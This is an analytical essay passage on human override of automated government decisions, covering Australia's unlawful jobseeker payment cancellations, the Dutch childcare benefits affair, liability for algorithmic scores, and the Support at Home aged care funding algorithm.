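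The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) counts 985 unlawful decisions affecting 964 people between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024. Each of the 964 lost at least four weeks' income and had to apply again. About a quarter had a recorded vulnerability, such as a mental illness or homelessness. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with an average of 16% of people using the main employment service. A newspaper's figure of more than 300,000 refers to cancellations under a different provision, for people who fail to get back in touch after a suspension.

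The mistake began at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), where policy staff thought the lawyers understood how the automated system worked, and the lawyers thought policy staff understood what the new wording meant. The notes accompanying the bill described the amendment as reflecting existing practice, so the department changed neither its procedures nor its software. Its quality checks missed the problem for 17 months. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports that outside lawyers noticed it in September 2023 while advising on something else, and the department then took almost ten months to stop the cancellations.

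An override button would not have been enough, because staff did not know they had a choice. The decision might also have passed the British test, because an official had considered the person's excuse. An agency could argue that this was meaningful human involvement, even though nobody had considered the penalty.

These cancellations remain on hold. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (2026), the department's secretary, Simon Duggan, expected them to resume in early 2027, with human involvement and discretion wherever the law requires it. Two other parts of the framework restarted on 26 October 2026, according to DEWR's *Assuring integrity Targeted Compliance Framework*.

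Parliament could also let software exercise discretion. iTnews reported in July 2026 that a disability insurance bill would allow computers to make "evaluative determinations", including decisions that involve discretion. The Commonwealth Ombudsman notes that courts have not yet given clear guidance on whether a person must exercise every discretion, and advises agencies to get independent legal advice before automating discretionary decisions.

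### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The way officials and judges read the law ruined many families in the Dutch scandal, which is best known for the tax authority's discriminatory selection of parents to investigate. Parents received an allowance towards childcare and paid part of the cost themselves. If they could not prove that they had paid all of their share, the authority reclaimed the whole year's allowance. A family that had received €10,000 and could prove it had paid all but €200 of its share might have to repay the full €10,000.

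For years, the country's highest administrative court accepted that the statute did not allow anything milder. In October 2019 it reversed its position and held that the authority could take account of what parents had actually paid. Parliament had not changed the wording in the meantime, so the law could have been read to allow for hardship all along. Parliament added an explicit hardship clause in 2020, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

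The rule against fettering, or any similar principle, is little use in such a case because it protects discretion only where courts agree it exists. The tax authority and the judges would both have opposed a caseworker who thought a demand for €10,000 was monstrous. Better software or more human review of each file would have led to the same demand.

### Who is liable

Public agencies remain responsible for their automated decisions. Australian social security law treats decisions made by the framework's software as decisions of the department's secretary. The agency usually bears the financial cost too. By 1 December 2025, the government had repaid 604 of the 964 jobseekers a total of $872,963.80, an average of about $1,445 each. The Commonwealth Ombudsman thought the process was unfair because people who wanted more money had to find old records to prove losses the department had caused.

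The law on an individual worker's liability is less settled, because courts have rarely considered whether a worker was liable for following or rejecting a score. English law ordinarily judges professional negligence by what a competent person in the same job would have done with the information available at the time, so neither following nor rejecting a score is negligent in itself.

The hotline screener's software suggests dismissing the report about the nine-year-old. If she does so despite the teacher's warning about a violent man, and the child is hurt, the low score is a poor defence because the tool does not use what the caller has just said. She has a much better defence if a hidden software fault erased the family's history and no reasonable check would have revealed it. Responsibility would then lie with the agency or its supplier.

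Now suppose that the score is 19, and she dismisses the report because investigators looked into the same allegation last week and found the child safe. If the child later comes to harm, it will look as though she should have followed the score. A court should still ask whether her decision was reasonable when she made it. If she lacked the power to override the score, she may have broken her employer's rules, but that is separate from negligence.

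In practice, overriding the tool is probably riskier for her. An override leaves a record of her name and reasons, while agreement may leave only a click. That record could protect her if her reasons were good, but anyone reading it after a child's death will already know the outcome. An agency that wants honest overrides could promise not to discipline staff for reasonable ones that turn out badly, and make clear that following the score does not excuse ignoring obvious danger.

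Workers bound by a rule are not responsible for a result they cannot change, but they are responsible for the facts they enter. A caseworker who exaggerates a child's problems so that a foster family gets enough money may be helping the family, but she risks being fired for falsifying a record.

Many people harmed by a wrong decision cannot sue anyone for negligence. In 2019, the UK Supreme Court held in *Poole Borough Council v GN* that a council does not owe children a duty of care merely because it has powers to protect them from other people. In 1989, the US Supreme Court held in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* that a county had not violated the constitutional rights of a boy whose father beat him into a coma, even though social workers had received repeated reports of abuse. Claims under human rights law or state law may still succeed, but a family whose case a hotline wrongly dismisses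 cannot count on compensation, whether the mistake was in the score or in the screener's judgment.

Suppliers have faced little legal risk from such families. A revised EU directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects that cause injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and does not cover the loss of a benefit alone.

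Senior officials are sometimes held responsible, rather than the frontline workers who take the blame in a moral crumple zone. After Robodebt, the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including two former department heads, had breached the code of conduct. Those who had already left could not be fined or demoted.

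## Australia's aged care assessments: a system without an override

The Robodebt Royal Commission also recommended that agencies using automated systems publish their algorithms, explain decisions in plain language and offer a way to seek review. It separately recommended that a body monitor and audit automated decisions. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the federal health department had complied with neither recommendation in its aged care assessments.

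Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has set the funding for everyone who joins Support at Home, the Australian home care programme. Assessors cannot change the result, even when they think it is wrong. Each of the four positions on overrides implies a different remedy, and Australian politicians have proposed something close to most of them.

### From the interview to the funding level

A trained assessor visits the older person, or calls by telehealth in some remote areas, and asks about their health, mobility, memory and home circumstances. The assessor enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a structured digital questionnaire. It includes 11 validated instruments, which are standard tests that researchers have checked against what they are supposed to measure. The instruments in an early trial covered mobility, depression, incontinence and cognition, with a separate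 cognition test for Indigenous people. Assessors use only the instruments relevant to the person's condition.

A classification algorithm then works through three steps, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override*, a set of internal documents. It starts with what the person can do without help, such as walking or washing. Next it considers how well someone already meets the person's needs. If two men both need help to get dressed, this step separates the one whose daughter lives with him and helps him every morning from the one who lives alone. Finally it adjusts for "compounding factors" that make the case more complex than others with similar abilities and support. The Aged Care Rules 2025 spell out the first two steps but omit the equations that weigh the compounding factors.

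The algorithm determines whether the person qualifies for one of Support at Home's eight funding levels, the separate Commonwealth Home Support Programme, or no ongoing help. Placing someone one level too high or too low changes their funding by about $5,300 to $20,000 a year, according to the Hindustan Times.

A second algorithm decides the person's priority, which determines how long they wait for funding. People rated urgent get it within a month. A person can be assigned the right level of funding and still receive it too late to be much use. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* describes a complaint from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease, whose expected wait was ten to eleven months.

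An assessment delegate, who has not met the older person, checks that the assessor recorded everything accurately and signs the decision. Neither the delegate nor the assessor can substitute a different level or priority. The assessor still judges how to answer the questions, draws up the support plan and approves certain services within the limits of the result. Assessors may also depart from the tool to recommend end-of-life care, short-term restorative care, the transition care programme or a place in a nursing home.

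### How the override disappeared

In April 2023 the department began a three-month trial of the questionnaire that produced 22,002 assessments. The department then asked actuaries at Taylor Fry, a consulting firm, whether the data were good enough to build a classification system. The actuaries reviewed the data but did not analyse the model. They mainly considered a system that would run alongside human funding decisions in 2024–25, and said that whether it could replace the human decision-maker was outside their scope. They thought it prudent to run such a system before it affected anyone's funding, and urged the department to validate the data further.

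Fewer than 3% of trial participants, or at most about 660 people, completed the depression scale, and the same was true of each incontinence scale. The actuaries thought this was probably because few people met the criteria for using these scales. Assessors also seldom used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to. A formula built on these data would be least reliable for depression and dementia, and critics now say that the later algorithm underrates both, though the gaps in the data don't prove that it misjudges either.

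The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that the decision to remove the override was made in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. Yet the department's early guidance told assessors they would have one, according to Liao in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. On the eve of the programme's launch, the department announced in an updated assessment manual that, from 1 November, assessors were not to use the override to change a person's ongoing home support, for example from level 3 to level 4.

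At first, a written instruction barred assessors from changing the level, but the software still had the override function, which prompted them for a reason when they used it. The department planned to monitor its use and raise any improper overrides with the assessors' employers as part of managing their contracts.

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing gave its reasons in talking points for calls to those organisations. It wanted consistent and equitable results, and it had legal guidance that section 81-10 of the Rules prescribed the criteria for each level and allowed no other result. Officials also prepared an answer for anyone who asked how they could know the algorithm was right without clinical judgement. They would say that the algorithm drew on more than 22,000 assessments, that assessors used their judgement when they filled in the questionnaire, and that the department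 would keep reviewing the results. The point about assessors' judgement is fair, but the number of assessments is a much weaker argument because it does not show that the algorithm assigns the right amount of care.

Senator Paul Scarr challenged the legal argument in *Senate Speech* (2026), pointing out that the ban appeared in a user guide and that section 81-10 does not mention overriding. But that omission does not give officials the power to depart from fixed criteria, and the Ombudsman also concluded that assessors have no such power under current law. The stronger objection is that the government wrote the Rules. Its legal advice explains why assessors have to follow them, but not why they contain no exception for plainly wrong results.

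### The government's defence

Sam Rae, the aged care minister, defended the system in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Melbourne Drive* (2026). He said that a human always carries out the clinical assessment. He also made the equal-treatment argument for a binding rule, saying that the software only applies the Rules, which have to be the same for everyone.

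Rae also said that some people had waited up to ten months for an assessment under the old system, while about $4 billion sat unspent in the accounts of people who had been given more than they used. The Australian National Audit Office put the average wait at 53.5 days in October 2025, and Rae said waits were consistently under a month by March 2026. Faster assessments are a benefit, particularly for people whose health is getting worse, but they don't seem to require a binding result. An assessor who has already spent hours on a case could record a different level in a few minutes.

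The rationing argument is more persuasive. Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help on 30 June 2026. If assessors completed 200,000 assessments a year and raised a tenth of them by one level, at an average cost of $10,000 each, the increases would cost $200 million a year. Some of that money might otherwise have gone to people in the queue. According to Rae, a later assessment can never lower a person's budget, so a mistaken increase would also be hard to undo.

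However, a lack of money may not be keeping people in the queue. The MP Rebekha Sharkie told Parliament that the government had underspent by $1.4 billion in the last financial year, and cited industry figures suggesting that providers could have served another 30,000 people. Rae blamed the underspending on providers' limited capacity. If he is right, extra hours for one person may still take a care worker away from another, whereas the industry's figures would mean the government could fund many exceptions without making anyone wait longer.

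Rae also defended the system by saying that people had asked for about 800 reviews out of 180,000 assessments since November, less than half a percent.

### What the critics object to

The critics' technical complaint is about how the algorithm's estimates of need were produced. Ideally, developers would assess many older people, record the care they received, and find which amounts of care led to good results for people with different needs. The Hindustan Times article says there is no public evidence that anyone did this. Instead, experts estimated from assessment answers how much support a person would need. A formula built this way can apply the experts' opinions more consistently than the experts do, as Goldberg's equations did for the clinicians he studied. But if the experts misjudged how much help a person with dementia needs, the formula will repeat their mistake for everyone with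 dementia.

The article adds that each of the 11 instruments has its own error rate and that these errors compound. This is only partly right, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out when a formula adds up several scores. Errors are most dangerous near a cut-off between two levels, where one wrong answer can cost a person thousands of dollars a year.

People with motor neurone disease (MND) can quickly lose the ability to walk, swallow or breathe unaided, but the tool repeatedly underrated the urgency of their cases. On 3 June 2026 the government announced a priority pathway for them. Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman, called this proof that the tool did not work. A defender of rules could fairly reply that binding rules are supposed to improve this way, because changing the rule helps everyone with the disease and not only those with a determined assessor.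 But the change came seven months after the launch, which is a long time for someone with MND, and people with rarer conditions may not have a charity to campaign for their own pathway.

Some objections come from people close to the system. Lynda Henderson, a consultant who served on a working group that helped design the tool, said she felt "fury" at what it had become. HelloCare (2026) reports that she considered the final version a betrayal of what the group had meant to build. Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged care advisory panel, compared it to Robodebt. In both cases, staff could see that a result was wrong but could not correct it. However, Robodebt used a calculation that the law did not allow, whereas the law prescribes the aged care tool's result.

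Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that Ageing Australia, which represents providers, gave the government more than 150 examples of incorrect results. These are worth investigating, but providers gain when their clients have more funding, and the examples don't show how common errors are. Some complaints may also be about cuts that the algorithm didn't cause. In the radio interview, the presenter described a man with motor neurone disease whose care had fallen from 14 hours a week to nine and a half, but she suggested that his budget might have stayed the same while prices rose.

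At a Senate hearing, the independent senator David Pocock asked what the assessors were for if they could not override the result. One answer is that they supply the information on which the formula entirely depends. According to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, the Ombudsman also found that the department had not verified that all assessors held the required clinical qualifications. A formula cannot produce consistent results if unqualified people fill in the questionnaire, and it would also be unwise to let them overrule it.

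### Counting the reviews

By early June 2026, review requests had reached 989, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. Liao reports that the department had finalised 606 of them. Reviewers affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. Applicants withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. These figures leave 65 finalised requests unexplained.

Reviewers therefore decided at least 224 cases on their merits and changed 132 of them (59%). Neither that percentage nor the small number of requests, which the minister used to suggest that the algorithm is nearly always right, measures how often it is wrong. The review figures are compatible with any error rate from below 0.1%, if the 132 changed decisions were the only mistakes among the 180,000 assessments, to 59%, if the reviewed cases were typical.

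The reviewed cases are very unlikely to be typical, because people mostly ask for a review when they think their level is too low. But many people with a good case will not ask. They have to apply in writing within 28 days, often without knowing how the algorithm reached its result, and may then wait up to 90 days for an answer. A frail person who lives alone may just accept the decision. If a tenth of the 180,000 people had received too little and only 4% of them had asked for a review, they would have made 720 requests, which is within the minister's total.

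A review may also test the wrong thing. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing reads the law as requiring reviewers to apply the same Rules as everyone else. They might raise a person's level because the assessor had recorded something wrongly, which would be a human error rather than the algorithm's. Or they might affirm a level that any doctor would think too low, because the formula had followed the Rules correctly. The department's documents do not count these cases separately, so even a review of all 180,000 assessments might miss the fault that critics complain about most.

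The minister's own way of counting shows an increase in requests. The department completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, so the 170 requests that year came to fewer than 1 in 1,000. The 800 requests since November came to more than 4 in 1,000. Publicity, a new law and a change in who qualified could all have contributed to the increase, but it still suggests that people are less content than they were before.

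### Parliament and the Ombudsman

On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore the override. The Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) says the Greens, the Coalition and Pocock sponsored it together. Under the bill, qualified assessors could overturn a result if they believed the tool had underrated a person's needs or priority. Decision notices would have to explain how the tool was used, and anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 could ask for a backdated reassessment. As Aged Care Insite describes it, assessors could use the override only to raise a result, as with the discretionary override in South Australia's child protection service.

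As the bill passed, Rae promised that the government would devise its own form of human oversight (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*), though the government opposed the bill itself. In August, Labor moved to shut down debate on the bill in the House of Representatives, where it has a majority, and Aged Care Insite described the bill as stalled.

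The Senate went further on 18 August. In a non-binding motion, printed in The Greens' *Labor humiliation* (2026), it called on the government to abolish the tool, replace it with a tested system designed with clinical experts, and restore the human override.

The Ombudsman's report of 26 October found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, had not adequately explained how answers lead to results, and had made too little use of complaints to detect faults. The department replied that it had tested the IAT's questions in 22,000 live trials and had used more than 200,000 later assessments to adjust the algorithm. The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, objected that the department's trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Orange City Life quotes his view that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair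 and consistent".

Anderson's report is good evidence that the department lacked proper grounds for confidence in its system. It does not show that many results are wrong, because he did not measure the algorithm's clinical accuracy or how often people received the wrong result. The department had published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, but Anderson said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use that information to reproduce people's results.

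One of his ten recommendations was a law letting assessment delegates substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. Unlike the Senate's bill, this could cover results that are too high as well as too low. Like Rochford's referrals to senior housing officers, it would probably make exceptions more consistent but leave them to someone who has not met the applicant.

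The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed instead to an escalation route for complex cases. The government had announced the route on 16 October and expects to open it in January 2027 for people in exceptional circumstances. According to Liao, the route lets assessors change what goes into the system, but the algorithm still determines funding. That would help if an assessor had missed something, but not if the questionnaire has nowhere to record the relevant fact. It could also encourage assessors to adjust the answers until the algorithm produces the right level, as caseworkers did in Wisconsin.

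A Senate committee then recommended that the government immediately change the law to allow an override at the point of assessment. Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) says the committee wants clinicians to have this power. The proposal was one of 19 recommendations in the committee's November interim report. Labor senators reserved their comments for the final report, and the committee extended its inquiry until November 2027. An independent review of the classification and priority algorithms is due to report in the first half of 2027.

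The same dispute may soon reach disability services. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports that Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme is moving towards computer-guided tools that generate people's budgets. Parliament has passed the scheme's latest reforms, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *The NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill 2026*.

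### What each position would change

People who think staff should follow the rule would keep the algorithm binding and improve it. They would add the conditions it handles badly, as the government did with MND, and check that assessors record similar people in similar ways. They could also argue that an override would mostly help people with articulate families. But the studies in which formulas matched or beat experts tested those formulas against what later happened to people. Nobody has published such a test of this algorithm, so for now they can defend it as consistent but not as accurate.

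Those who want professionals to have the last word would make the result advisory and let the assessor who visited the person at home set the level. The Senate committee's proposal comes closest to this. Assessors could correct absurd results immediately, but the department would first have to make sure they were qualified, and the government would have to decide who pays when they set generous levels.

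Supporters of limited overrides would probably prefer the Ombudsman's version. A delegate could change a level on stated grounds, such as a rapidly progressing illness, and the department would count how often each ground was justified. They might accept the January 2027 route as a first step, but would want the reviewer to be able to change the funding as well as the answers.

Critics who doubt that individual override is a good safeguard, such as Green, would say that the government should have tested assessors and the algorithm together before the launch. They would welcome the independent review, and might want to suspend the algorithm's power over funding until the review was finished. They would also worry that a new override would make an untested formula look safe. The Senate shares this concern in its motion to abolish the tool, though it also asks for an override.

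The department could settle much of this with a sample of a few thousand people. Two assessors would visit each person separately and complete the questionnaire, which would show how much the result depends on who asks the questions. Each assessor would also record the level they would choose before seeing the algorithm's. A panel of clinicians would then examine the person and set a level without seeing the assessors' choices or the algorithm's. If assessors disagreed with the algorithm about 300 people and the panel sided with the assessors in 220 of those cases, there would be a strong argument for an override, but if it sided with the algorithm in 220, the government would have a good reason to keep the rule binding. If the two assessors often produced different levels for the same person, better training and clearer questions would matter more than whether assessors can override the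 algorithm.

A panel of clinicians may share the assessors' habits, so the department would also need to know what happens to people after they are assessed. It could allow overrides in some randomly chosen regions for a year and compare falls, hospital admissions and moves into nursing homes with those in other regions. The trial would also show what overrides cost, whether the queue grew, and whether the extra help went to the people in most need or to those who argued best. Some evidence may be available sooner, because the tool has been in use since 2024. If the department kept records of the overrides that assessors made before November 2025, it could find out what has happened since to the people whose results were changed.
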